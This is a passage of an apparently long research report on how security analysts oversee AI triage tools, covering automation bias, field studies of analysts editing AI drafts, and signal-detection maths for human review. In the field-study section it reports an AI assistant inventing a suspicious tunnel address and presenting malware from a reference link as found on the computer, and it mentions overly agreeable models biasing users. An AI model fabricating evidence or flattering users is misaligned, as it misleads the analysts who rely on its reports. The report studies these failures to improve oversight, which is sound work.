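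Bono found that analysts with up to a year's experience caught eight to nine percentage points more attacks than more experienced analysts, and suggests that junior staff spend more of their day on reported emails. If so, recent practice at the task mattered more than seniority. But the trial had no group that received training, so it can't show whether practice with wrong verdicts would have lowered the 46%.

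Research in other fields had given some reason to expect professionals to do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers who had no knowledge of the task or stake in it. When specialists did their usual kind of work, researchers found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. In the phishing trial, professionals doing a familiar task still missed many more attacks, so a SOC shouldn't assume that expertise alone will protect its staff from automation bias.

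Effort may be part of the explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work and when they viewed AI more favourably. In the phishing trial, participants could agree with a verdict in one click but had to open the folder to find good reason to disagree.

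### Trials that report only average accuracy

Microsoft ran trials of its security assistant, Security Copilot, before it tested the phishing agent. Bono cites a 2024 randomised trial as evidence that staff worked faster and more accurately with the assistant, and two later studies that associated its use with improvements in live operations. In their survey of alert-screening research, Ndichu and colleagues class the 2024 trial as vendor or preprint evidence, separate from peer-reviewed field studies. They also found that few of the survey's 87 core studies came from production or field settings.

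Dropzone AI, a company that sells an AI investigator for SOCs, has promoted a similar comparison by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. According to Help Net Security's *Your SOC is tired, AI isn't*, 148 security professionals investigated alerts with AI assistance or by hand, and those with the AI were faster and more accurate. Dropzone AI says that accuracy improved by 22–29% and that 94% of participants viewed AI more positively afterwards.

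These results may well be right, but they don't show how people responded to wrong advice. If an assistant is usually correct, average accuracy will rise even if its users accept every mistake. The phishing trial would have looked like a complete success if Bono had published only the averages. A buyer who wants to know about oversight should ask for results from the cases where the AI was wrong. The warmer attitudes also deserve attention, because in the experiment with 2,784 people, those with favourable attitudes corrected fewer mistakes.

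### Explanations

Many products attach an explanation to each finding to help analysts judge it. In the research that Liu and Gao review, explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, but they reduced it when checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task alone.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation for security alerts. Twelve working security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security each classified 16 simulated alerts, four for each style, as a real threat, a harmless anomaly or a false positive. One style showed the AI's confidence as a bar. Another gave a rationale of two or three sentences. The counterfactual style described what would have changed the recommendation, such as the source address not being on a list of known threats. The hybrid style showed a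 confidence bar and let the participant open a rationale beneath it.

Participants classified 65% of alerts correctly with the confidence bar, 71% with the rationale, 78% with the counterfactual and 82% with the hybrid. The differences between the two best styles and the other two were statistically significant but modest. The largest, 17 percentage points on four alerts, is less than one extra correct answer per person. Participants were fastest with the rationale and found the counterfactual the most tiring. Rajhans observed that novices sometimes accepted rationales uncritically.

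The study provides less evidence about wrong advice. Rajhans does not report placing any errors among the AI's recommendations or counting how often participants followed a wrong one. Participants changed their initial judgement on 23% of alerts with the hybrid style and 12% with the confidence bar, but some of those changes may have been from right to wrong. The "trust calibration" score came from a questionnaire about trust, so a high score may only mean that participants trusted the AI a lot.

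The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether any of the four styles was better than a verdict alone. Participants spent about 17 to 21 seconds on an alert, enough to read a rationale and look at the alert's details, but hardly enough to trace a claim to its source. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, treats the resulting design advice as preliminary because the sample was small.

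Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24 about what they wanted from explanations. All had at least a year's experience. Participants said they would accept output from a less accurate system if the explanation seemed relevant and cited evidence. One participant reasoned that extra information that was right 60% of the time would still save time in about 60% of cases, and that analysts would learn which cases those were as they used the tool.

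This is a stated preference, and nobody in the study had to act on a wrong finding. It is still worrying, because Canale's tests of Gemini models showed that a false benign verdict can come with a relevant explanation and genuine evidence. The interviewee's plan also depends on feedback, which analysts rarely get when they wrongly close an alert. The analysts in the study tended to skip long explanations during triage and wanted a short summary with recommended actions, so they would often have little text to check.

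Rastogi and colleagues also propose explanations that adapt to the analyst's role, and report a small trial with ten alerts in which analysts took 3.3 minutes per alert instead of 4.1. They do not say how many people took part. Analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time with adaptive explanations and 64% without. But when the model is confident and wrong, an analyst whose trust matches its confidence has believed a mistake.

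### Confidence scores

A confidence score is useful only if the analyst knows at what level to act. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, derive that level from the cost of each kind of error. Suppose an alert has probability *p* of being an attack. Closing it has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a missed attack. Escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Escalation is therefore the cheaper choice whenever

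*p* ≥ cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack).

If a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, an alert should go to an analyst whenever the chance of an attack is above 1/11, or about 9%. An alert rated "85% benign" has a 15% chance of being an attack, so closing it without review would be a mistake even if the rating is accurate.

Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the idea on a public set of network records, using two standard classifiers and fixed rules in place of human analysts. One rule escalated every alert with a score of at least 50%. A second represented an analyst who trusts raw scores too much and escalated only alerts with a score of at least 70%. The proposed rule first corrected the scores to match the observed frequency of attacks, then applied the 9% threshold.

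With the simpler classifier, the proposed rule missed 2,286 attacks, compared with 23,693 under the 50% rule and 32,490 under the 70% rule, but false alarms rose from 12,959 under the 50% rule to 20,396. With the other classifier, the 70% rule hardly changed the number of missed attacks, while the proposed rule cut it from 27,400 to 77.

Chowdhury and Tanvir attribute these results to how an interface displays confidence, but most of the improvement follows directly from the much lower threshold. They also added a safety rule that escalates uncertain alerts, those with a corrected score between 45% and 55%. At a threshold of 9%, this rule makes no difference because those alerts are already escalated. They did not test whether real analysts would follow a 9% threshold. The paper includes a plan to test the displays with 25 students and 15 practitioners but leaves the study to future work.

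People also infer confidence from an AI's wording. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 34 people judged phishing emails and 24 judged network traffic. They made some judgments alone and others with a language model they could question. The phishing group represented ordinary email users. The traffic group studied or researched cybersecurity, but none worked as analysts. The models answered live, so the researchers did not choose when the models would be wrong.

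With a model's help, participants raised fewer false alarms on the emails and missed fewer attacks in the traffic. They accepted suggestions more readily when the model's answers sounded confident, whether or not they were right, and confident wrong answers made participants' errors worse. In pilot tests, models that agreed too readily with users had also biased the users' decisions, so the researchers instructed the models to reason independently.

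The improvement on network traffic is hard to interpret. Every participant judged two samples alone and then two with GPT-4, so some of the gain could have come from practice. The researchers had also told GPT-4 to treat each event as malicious unless it found convincing evidence otherwise, which was likely to reduce missed attacks. An assistant inclined to treat events as benign could have increased them.

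Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, ran two exploratory focus groups, one with a language model and one without. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes the participants as master's students with a background in cybersecurity. The group with the model did better at routine tasks such as spotting phishing emails and ranking passwords by strength, but sometimes followed the model's wrong suggestions on harder tasks, such as matching defences to advanced attackers. Students who scored high on a questionnaire about resilience (the ability to adapt and stay steady under stress) did well with or without the model, while some with low scores did worse when they used it. This finding is worth further research, but two groups of students are too few to justify a SOC selecting its reviewers by such a questionnaire.

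## What analysts do with AI findings at work

In a working SOC, nobody knows in advance which findings are wrong, but analysts have a real queue to clear and have to put their names to the result. One research team compared an AI assistant's drafts with the reports that analysts eventually filed. Others studied chatbot logs, built tools alongside analysts, or interviewed staff. These studies show how analysts behave, but none tested whether training changes that behaviour.

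### From the AI's draft to the filed report

The most detailed records come from Banstola and colleagues, mostly at the University of South Florida. They spent 14 months in the university SOC described earlier, where students do most of the triage. For the last four months, they offered their AI assistant to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered experienced, all with at least six months in the job. Analysts chose whether to use it and which tickets to give it.

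The researchers compared the assistant's draft with the filed report on 108 tickets. Three of the six analysts in the data handled 100 of the tickets. Analysts kept at least part of the draft's text on 98 tickets (91%), its verdict on 72 (67%) and its recommendation on 74 (69%).

Analysts rarely reworked AI drafts. Researchers scored how much of each draft remained in the filed ticket, on a scale where a fresh report on the same incident would score about 50%. More than half of the tickets scored at least 95%, and about a quarter scored below 75%. Analysts who rejected a draft usually wrote their own report instead of keeping the sound parts. If analysts had checked each claim, they would probably have kept parts of more drafts and changed the rest, though the filed text can't show how carefully anyone read the draft.

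The assistant recommended an action on 70 of the 108 tickets. On the other 38, its verdict was benign and it recommended doing nothing, so analysts had no action to remove. Analysts removed 34 of the 70 recommended actions, about half, usually while keeping most of the investigation that led to them. They removed two of those 34 only because somebody had already taken the action.

### Changes towards "benign"

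The table compares the assistant's verdicts with the analysts' final ones. Banstola and colleagues report several of these numbers, and the rest can be calculated from their totals.

| The assistant's draft verdict | Analyst filed benign | Analyst filed uncertain | Analyst filed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

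Analysts made the verdict less serious on 34 tickets and more serious on two. They never overturned a benign verdict.

On the 26 tickets that analysts changed from uncertain to benign, they also deleted the assistant's statement of uncertainty. Fifteen of these alerts concerned the Cloudflare tunnel pattern described earlier, and the analysts knew that students on this network set up such tunnels. That is a good reason to expect most of these alerts to be harmless, but a weaker reason to close any particular one, because an attacker's tunnel would match the same pattern. Deleting the uncertainty also means that a colleague who later opens the closed ticket can't see that the evidence was incomplete.

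In all seven outright conflicts, the assistant judged the alert malicious and the analyst filed it as benign. The researchers considered only one of these a clear error by the assistant. In that case, a Windows computer had contacted a harmless public service that tells a computer its internet address. The alert fired because some password-stealing malware uses such services to report where a victim is. For background, the alert linked to a page about one such program on VirusTotal, a website that collects scan results for suspicious files. The assistant took the file's hash (a digital fingerprint) from that link, looked it up, and reported the malware as though it had been found on the computer, although it also wrote in its draft that a search of the computer had found no matching activity.

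The other six conflicts were matters of judgement. In four of them, the firewall had already blocked incoming traffic that matched a known attack pattern. The assistant called the traffic malicious, and the analyst called the ticket benign because nothing had got through. Both verdicts are defensible, so a SOC has to decide whether "benign" means that nobody attacked or that no harm was done before it can count wrong verdicts.

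### Errors that analysts caught, and those nobody could count

On another ticket, the assistant named a tunnel address as suspicious, although the address did not appear in the alert or in any lookup. It had the right format and looked like the real evidence around it. The analyst learned that the address was made up only by asking where it had come from.

Analysts sent the assistant a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets, and asked for raw evidence on six. But they also worked outside the chat. They added their own screenshots to 51 reports, and on 12 tickets they supplied details about a device, user or network message that the assistant had failed to find. An analyst who had only a short conversation with the assistant may therefore still have checked its findings.

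Banstola and colleagues conclude that their observations seem to ease the worry that analysts will trust AI too much. But their analysts overruled the assistant almost entirely by making its verdicts less serious, which shows that they could resist a possible false alarm. They accepted every benign verdict they received, and false benign verdicts are where the phishing trial found the clearest over-reliance.

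Nobody knows whether any of those 38 verdicts was wrong, because the study had no independent ground truth. The researchers compared the assistant's verdict with that of a person who had just read the assistant's report. If the assistant had called an attack harmless and the analyst had agreed, the records would show a match. This may never have happened, since most alerts are harmless, but nobody could have identified a missed attack from this data, whether the assistant or the analyst made the mistake.

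The analysts were also experienced and used an unofficial research tool at their own risk, which gave them reasons to be careful that may not last. The researchers say that some caution was to be expected under these conditions, and that it would be interesting to see what happens once management approves such a tool.

### Why screenshots changed adoption

Analysts hardly used the assistant in the first four weeks, when it presented lookup results only as text, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The first ticket with screenshots of the source pages attached appeared on 28 May 2026. Analysts put three tickets through the assistant before then and 105 afterwards. In the last four weeks of measurement, they used it on 47.9% of the SOC's tickets.

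The analysts already attached screenshots to the reports they wrote by hand, and reviewers expected them. With the screenshots supplied, the analysts could confirm a result at a glance and file the screenshot as evidence. They kept at least some of the screenshots on 90% of the later tickets.

The researchers improved the report's layout in July, and analysts wrote their own standing instructions for the assistant, which may also have contributed. Analysts kept a median of 98.2% of the draft on the 55 tickets that ran under their own instructions, compared with 69.8% on the 38 that ran under the original ones. Analysts evidently reuse more of a report when it looks like one they would have written, so reuse is a poor measure of accuracy. The instructions could also set the order of lookups and when the assistant stopped pursuing a line of inquiry, so an analyst with a blind spot could have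 passed it on to the assistant.

A screenshot proves that a source returned a certain result. In the malware case, a genuine screenshot of the VirusTotal page would have contained no information about the computer in the alert. Staff who use screenshots have to check that the file, machine and time shown belong to the case.

### Asking for help and receiving a verdict

With an earlier generation of tools, analysts decided what to ask. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent over ten months to GPT-4, a model released in 2023. According to a summary by Ndichu and colleagues, 31% of queries were about understanding, analysing or writing commands, and 22% were about writing or editing text. Many conversations were a single exchange.

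eSentire reports that only 4% of analysts' queries asked for an explicit recommendation, and takes this as proof that analysts preferred to make the decisions themselves. CSIRO, the Australian national science agency that led the research, similarly reports that analysts wanted evidence and context for their own decisions. eSentire has since built an AI product on these findings, so it has an interest in interpreting them favorably.

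The queries show what analysts asked for, but not how much the answers influenced them. An analyst who asks what a suspicious command does, and learns that it is a routine update, has received something close to a verdict without asking for one. The tools have also changed. The assistant at the university SOC gave a verdict on every ticket, whether or not the analyst wanted one, so the 4% may be weak evidence of how staff work with current systems.

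*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes the adoption of AI tools in a multinational company's SOC. For six months, two doctoral students worked with the security team and built the tools with them, in a study with 18 participants. One tool wrote search queries for the SIEM. An early version couldn't take in the details of an alert, so it filled the gaps with generic or invented values. Analysts disliked it, but they used it more after the students added a box for log data and the analysts contributed examples from their own investigations.

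Hahn and colleagues report that analysts treated the tools' output as provisional. They considered whether they could quickly compare a result with what they already knew, whether similar inputs gave stable answers, and whether checking took more effort than the tool saved. These tests are sensible, but an answer can pass all three and still be wrong. One participant said that the tool helped "with things I don't know", but people are least able to recognise mistakes about things they don't know.

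The study did not measure whether the analysts' decisions were accurate. It is also not fully independent of the university study, because two researchers worked on both. Each team evaluated tools it had built.

### What practitioners say about over-reliance

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Seven were analysts, and the rest were security engineers, managers and staff who test defences by attacking them. All had used language models. Each drew an ideal workflow that included a language model, argued against it, and then rated five risks the researchers had chosen: invented information, bias, declining performance over time, data leaks and over-reliance.

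In almost all the interviews, participants rated over-reliance highest, mainly because they feared it would lead to missed attacks. One security chief summed up the change from older tools, which had mostly raised false alarms: "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." A few participants admitted they didn't always verify a model's output. The real number may be higher, since people have reason to overstate how thoroughly they check.

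Participants mostly blamed over-reliance on people and working conditions. Thurner and colleagues grouped their explanations into seven human factors.

| Factor | How participants explained it |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Analysts who know less about a subject trust suggestions more than senior colleagues do |
| Familiarisation | Constant use weakens the ability to check independently |
| Normalisation | As trust grows, people drift into accepting output uncritically |
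| Time pressure | A heavy workload makes the AI's answer an attractive shortcut |
| Burnout and fatigue | Exhausted analysts have less capacity for critical evaluation |
| Presentation | A wrong answer can come with a coherent explanation |
| Identification | Analysts feel less personally accountable when an AI system shares the decision |

Practitioners offered these explanations, and the study did not test them. At least one may not hold for every task, because less experienced analysts were better than their seniors at catching attacks in the phishing trial. Familiarisation and normalisation are also hard for people to notice in themselves. One SOC manager predicted that staff would skip a review because the tool had been working well, then skip it again, until the model was making decisions that nobody had chosen to hand over.

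A training course can address only part of this list. A trainer can, for example, show analysts a persuasive report that is wrong. But if analysts accept such reports because they have forty more waiting, the SOC needs more staff or fewer alerts.

Participants recommended safeguards more often than they used them. Almost all suggested letting the model search the organisation's own documents before answering, but only one reported doing so. Several proposed training a model further on security data, but none had done it. They regarded hosting models on their own machines as an easy solution to data leaks, yet 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud models in their SOCs. Participants also suggested regular awareness training against over-reliance, which Thurner and colleagues classify as an idea for the future.

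Human review was the main exception, since participants described it as current practice. A majority also wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. The university study suggests a problem with this plan, because analysts there changed most of the assistant's uncertain verdicts to benign. If analysts learn that nearly all of a cautious system's warnings are harmless, they may start to close the real ones too.

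The sample came largely from Western Europe, and the researchers found many participants through their own contacts. Asking people to rate over-reliance may also have made it seem more important. The committee that accepted the paper was concerned that the researchers labelled a finding as based on experience, rather than expectation, if even one participant had met it in practice. Some problems may therefore look better established than they are.

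### Does unaided skill fade?

An analyst who checks an AI investigation needs to know how to investigate without AI. If regular use of AI weakens that skill, a SOC could gradually lose the ability to audit its own tools. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces this argument to Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. She argued that as a system does more, its operators get less practice and are less ready for the rare occasions when they have to take over.

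*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the decay of a skill through disuse. An experienced analyst who has grown rusty may recover by practising again, but a recruit who has always started from an AI report never acquired the skill and still needs to learn it.

Measured evidence of skill loss is limited and comes from outside security. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites studies from medicine and other high-stakes fields as showing that reliance on AI diagnosis can reduce a practitioner's ability to work independently. These studies make the concern credible for skilled professionals, but they don't give a rate of skill loss for SOC analysts, whose work involves different skills and who may use AI for a different share of it.

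*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people about general problem-solving at three points in time. The share who regarded AI as normal for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%. On difficult tasks, independent problem-solving and confidence in checking answers both fell substantially by the third survey. The paper describes this as an erosion of skill, but people may instead be solving fewer problems alone because AI is convenient, and they may have become less confident about checking its answers because they have learned how hard that is.

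Many other studies compare heavy and light users of AI at a single point in time. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews this work and notes that heavier users score lower on critical thinking, but that such comparisons do not show that their critical thinking declined. People who already found critical thinking difficult may have turned to AI more often. In one study of Chinese university students, those who reported more dependence on AI also reported poorer critical thinking, though this link was weaker among students with better information literacy. That is mildly encouraging for training, but the finding is a correlation based on the students' own reports.

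Claims about how AI will affect security staff's skills are mostly predictions. One analyst interviewed by Thurner and colleagues expected skills to fade as the ability to read a paper map has, and feared a generation that could not run a SOC without language models. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* warns that automating entry-level tasks may remove the work through which newcomers learn. It quotes Bainbridge's concern that automated systems supervised by former manual operators are "riding on their skills", which later generations can't be expected to have.

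The field studies offer some reason to take this seriously. Towards the end of the university study, one of the assistant's most frequent users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." But the same analyst said the assistant left more time to examine tickets in depth, which could strengthen their skills. In the company SOC, a new recruit said they started investigations with the AI tool and thought it could help train others. Two participants in the Thurner interviews described AI systems that already help train or advise junior staff, and one said onboarding had become much faster. Faster onboarding is a benefit, but it doesn't show how well those recruits can work when the system is wrong or unavailable.

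None of these field studies tested how well analysts worked without AI both before and after they adopted it. CSIRO plans to examine two years of query logs, which may show how analysts' habits change. To measure changes in skill, a SOC would have to test analysts on comparable cases without AI, once before they start using the tool and at intervals afterwards, and compare their results with those of colleagues who don't use it. Without the first test, the SOC couldn't tell whether analysts who did poorly later had lost a skill or never had it.

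### What observation and interviews can establish

Ticket records are good evidence of what analysts file under real working conditions. They revealed that analysts are more likely to keep an AI system's evidence than its judgement, which the phishing trial could not have shown because it allowed only two answers. Interviews can uncover practices that leave no record, such as skipped checks, and suggest causes that researchers hadn't considered. But practitioners can't report attacks they never noticed, however many are interviewed.

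The university SOC could partly fill this gap with the tickets it already has. Banstola and colleagues suggest hiring independent analysts to redo some of them. The comparison would be fairer if those analysts couldn't see the AI's draft or the original decision. It would make sense to start with the 71 tickets that analysts filed as benign, although a sample that small might contain no missed attacks.

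Finding out why analysts accept a wrong verdict requires an experiment. Thurner and colleagues propose one in which junior and senior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model, while the experimenters vary the explanations, citations and confidence indicators. Measuring the effect of instruction also requires a comparison group. The researchers studying the university's analysts briefed them on the assistant's limits before they received it, and told them not to treat its output as authoritative. Because every analyst was briefed, it is impossible to tell whether the briefing made them more careful.

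## What human review can catch, worked out in numbers

A SOC deciding how much human review to require needs a rough idea of how many attacks the review will catch and how long it will take. The phishing trial can provide these numbers, which field studies can't. Its rates describe how analysts behaved but don't show what training would change. The closest training evidence using the same measures comes from intelligence analysts who judged images.

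### A thousand reported emails

Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 200 are malicious. The agent flags 80% of the attacks (a recall of 0.8), and 80% of the emails it flags are attacks (a precision of 0.8). It therefore flags 200 emails, 160 of them correctly, and calls the other 800 benign, including 40 attacks. Bono used the same proportions for his pessimistic scenario, but the totals below are new calculations from his published rates and times.

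| Workflow | Attacks found (of 200) | False alarms | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The SOC accepts every verdict without review | 160 | 40 | 0 |
| Analysts review only the flagged emails | 141 | 22 | 9 |
| Analysts review everything and see the verdicts | 162 | 128 | 33 |
| As above, but analysts judge the 800 "benign" emails without seeing the verdict | 174 | 288 | 41 |
| Analysts work without the agent | 164 | 285 | 38 |

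The aware group, which saw the agent's verdicts, confirmed 88% of the correct malicious verdicts, or 141 of 160. If analysts also reviewed the benign verdicts, they would catch 54% of the 40 attacks hidden among them, or about 22. At the control group's 17% miss rate, they would catch about 33. But the control group also raised more false alarms. At its rate, false alarms among the 760 harmless emails that the agent called benign would rise from about 106 to 266, which is about 14 more for each additional attack caught.

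Analysts who review only the flagged emails find fewer attacks than they would by accepting every verdict, because they dismiss 19 real attacks while correctly clearing 18 harmless emails. Reviewing everything with the verdicts visible takes 33 hours and yields only two more attacks than no review, because the analysts catch 22 attacks among the benign verdicts but dismiss 19 among the malicious ones. A SOC could keep more of the gain by requiring stronger evidence to dismiss a flagged email than to escalate one marked benign.

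These totals are rough. Bono's summary table gives the control group a recall of 79%, or 158 attacks found without the agent, but his separate rates imply 164. The fourth row also assumes that the control group's rates would hold for the 800 emails. One in five emails in that group's queue was an attack, compared with one in twenty of the 800, and analysts who knew attacks were rarer might become less suspicious.

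### Sensitivity and criterion

The control group caught more of the hidden attacks but also raised more false alarms, so it isn't obvious which group was better at telling attacks from harmless emails. Signal detection theory separates that ability from a person's readiness to call an email an attack. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the standard method. Each email arouses some degree of suspicion, and the analyst calls it malicious when that suspicion passes a threshold. Attacks arouse more suspicion on average, but the ranges for attacks and harmless emails overlap.

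The calculation needs two rates. The hit rate *H* is the share of attacks that the analyst calls attacks, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of harmless cases that the analyst calls attacks. Sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) are then

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the person can't tell attacks from harmless cases, and higher values mean the person tells them apart better. A c of 0 means the person favours neither answer, while a negative c means they lean towards calling cases attacks and a positive c means they lean towards calling them harmless.

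For the emails that the agent called benign, the trial's rates give these values:

| Group | *H* | *F* | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (no verdict) | 0.83 | 0.35 | 1.34 | −0.28 |
| Aware (saw "benign") | 0.54 | 0.14 | 1.18 | +0.49 |

The benign verdict mainly made analysts less ready to call an email an attack. The groups differ little in sensitivity but a lot in criterion. With the control group's sensitivity and its own criterion, the aware group would have missed about 43% of the attacks. The criterion therefore accounts for roughly 26 of the 29 percentage points by which its miss rate exceeded the control group's.

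*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found a similar effect in a different task. In the study, 290 members of the public judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, others explored the evidence without a recommendation, and a control group had no AI. Recommendations made participants readier to say that the theme was present, but had no significant effect on sensitivity or overall accuracy. Those who explored the evidence were about as ready to say so as the control group, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

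Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but knowledge had no significant effect on the criterion. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. That conclusion is too strong for a study of word puzzles with lay participants, but it is consistent with the phishing trial, where professionals also changed their criterion.

### Whether the lower readiness is a mistake

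Some of this change is reasonable. If an agent's benign verdicts are right 95% of the time, an analyst who ignores them is discarding information. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) models a person who works with an automated classifier and shows that the best strategy is to use two criteria, one for cases the system flags and a stricter one for cases it doesn't. The best position depends on how common attacks are, how sensitive the person is, and how the costs of the two errors compare, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains. Under the standard assumptions it is

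best c = ln[(harmless cases ÷ attacks) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed attack)] ÷ d′

The 800 emails include 19 harmless ones for every attack. If a missed attack counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the ratio Chowdhury and Tanvir used, the best criterion for someone with the aware group's sensitivity is about +0.54, close to the group's actual +0.49. The control group's −0.28 would be best only if a missed attack counted about 28 times as much. Under the trial's own scoring, four points to one, the aware group should have been even more reluctant to flag emails.

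So the analysts' 46% miss rate may reflect a sensible response to what Bono had told them about the agent and how he paid them, rather than carelessness. But the agent's accuracy can change without anyone noticing. If attackers adopt a method that the agent handles badly, a larger share of the cases it calls benign will be attacks, and analysts who still rely on the old 95% figure will be too reluctant to call an attack.

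### How far to trust these values

The trial's data give d′ and c only for whole groups, because each participant saw a single attack with a false benign verdict. Each person's hit rate on such emails was therefore either 0 or 100%, and z is infinite at both. Averaging hit rates across people before converting them to z can distort the result, because z doesn't rise in a straight line with the rate. *Using a multinomial tree model for detecting mixtures in perceptual detection* cites several studies that found this kind of distortion when fitting non-linear models to group averages. A rough calculation from the group sizes and p-values suggests that the difference in d′ could easily be due to chance, while the difference in c is too large to be.

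The formulas also assume that suspicion follows a normal curve of the same width for attacks and for harmless cases. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes-or-no answers can't test this assumption. If it is false, d′ varies with the criterion. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* compared d′ with measures that allow for unequal widths in 11 sets of visual-detection data. On average, d′ was about 30% higher than those measures, and it overstated performance most for people with strict criteria. If the same holds for phishing, the aware group's real sensitivity was further below the control group's than the d′ values of 1.18 and 1.34 indicate, and the verdict may also have made people worse at telling attacks from harmless cases.

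Papers also differ in what c refers to. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the task is to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice, and a negative c means a tendency to accept advice. An analyst who accepts too many benign verdicts would therefore have a negative c in that paper and a positive c in this report.

### What training would have to change

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the oversight of AI as a signal detection problem. Sensitivity is how well analysts tell attacks from harmless activity, and criterion is how readily they call something an attack. The two need different teaching. Telling analysts to be more suspicious changes the criterion, so they catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms. Stanislaw and Todorov describe jury research in which instructions about the meaning of "reasonable doubt" changed how willing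 jurors were to convict, but not how well they told the guilty from the innocent. Raising hits and reducing false alarms together requires greater sensitivity, which trainers could plausibly build by teaching analysts where to find evidence and what it should look like.

There seems to be room for people to seek more information more often. In the phishing study *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, participants judged about three in four emails correctly, but they chose to seek more information for only 8% of phishing emails and 7% of genuine ones.

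In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) measured both quantities before and after a lesson. Thirty-two US government intelligence analysts judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute session on the visible flaws of AI-generated images, and then judged 40 more. The lesson included real photographs with flaws such as compression marks, to teach analysts that a flaw alone doesn't prove an image is artificial. Sensitivity rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003). The criterion moved 0.12 towards calling images AI-generated, a change that was not statistically significant.

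The paper's main result, a nine-point rise in accuracy, is less reliable. Half the analysts saw one set of images first and half saw the other, and the regression term behind the nine points reflects how much harder one set was. Using the published coefficients to compare each set before and after training gives a gain of five or six points. The sensitivity figure doesn't have this problem because it averages over both orders. But every analyst received the lesson, so practice alone could explain part of the gain, and nobody tested whether the gain lasted.

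No security study has shown a gain of 0.36 from training. Applying it to the 800 emails anyway shows what a gain of that size would be worth:

| Change to the aware group | Attacks found (of 40) | False alarms (of 760) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 106 |
| The control group's criterion, same sensitivity | 32 | 289 |
| Sensitivity up by 0.36, same criterion | 24 | 79 |
| Both | 34 | 238 |

Better sensitivity improves both columns, but a gain of this size catches fewer than three more attacks. To catch 83% of the attacks while raising false alarms on only 14% of harmless emails, analysts would need a d′ of about 2.03, an increase of 0.85. They may not achieve that by reading the same folder more carefully. Evidence from outside the folder, such as sign-in records or a call to the supposed sender, might help more because it can distinguish cases that look identical in the folder.

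### Sampling closed cases

A SOC that lets its agent close cases can still check a random sample of them. Suppose a share *p* of the closed cases are attacks, and a reviewer recognises an attack with probability *H*. The chance of finding at least one attack in *n* cases is

1 − (1 − *p* × *H*)ⁿ

This table gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one attack in a large set of closed cases. The two lower hit rates come from the control and aware groups.

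| Share of closed cases that are attacks | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer who catches 83% | Reviewer who catches 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 71 | 110 |
| 1% | 299 | 360 | 554 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,608 | 5,547 |

Hiding the agent's verdict from the reviewer could therefore reduce the work by more than a third, if the reviewer then performs as the control group did. The share of attacks a reviewer catches also affects what a clean sample means. If a perfect reviewer finds no attacks in a sample of 59 closed cases, the SOC can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of all closed cases are attacks. If the reviewer catches only 54% of attacks, the same result lets the SOC be equally confident only that the rate is below about 9%.

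If 5% of the 71 tickets that the university SOC's analysts filed as benign were attacks, an independent reviewer with the control group's hit rate would very probably find at least one. If only 1% were attacks, the chance of finding one would be about 45%, so the SOC could learn little from a review that found none.

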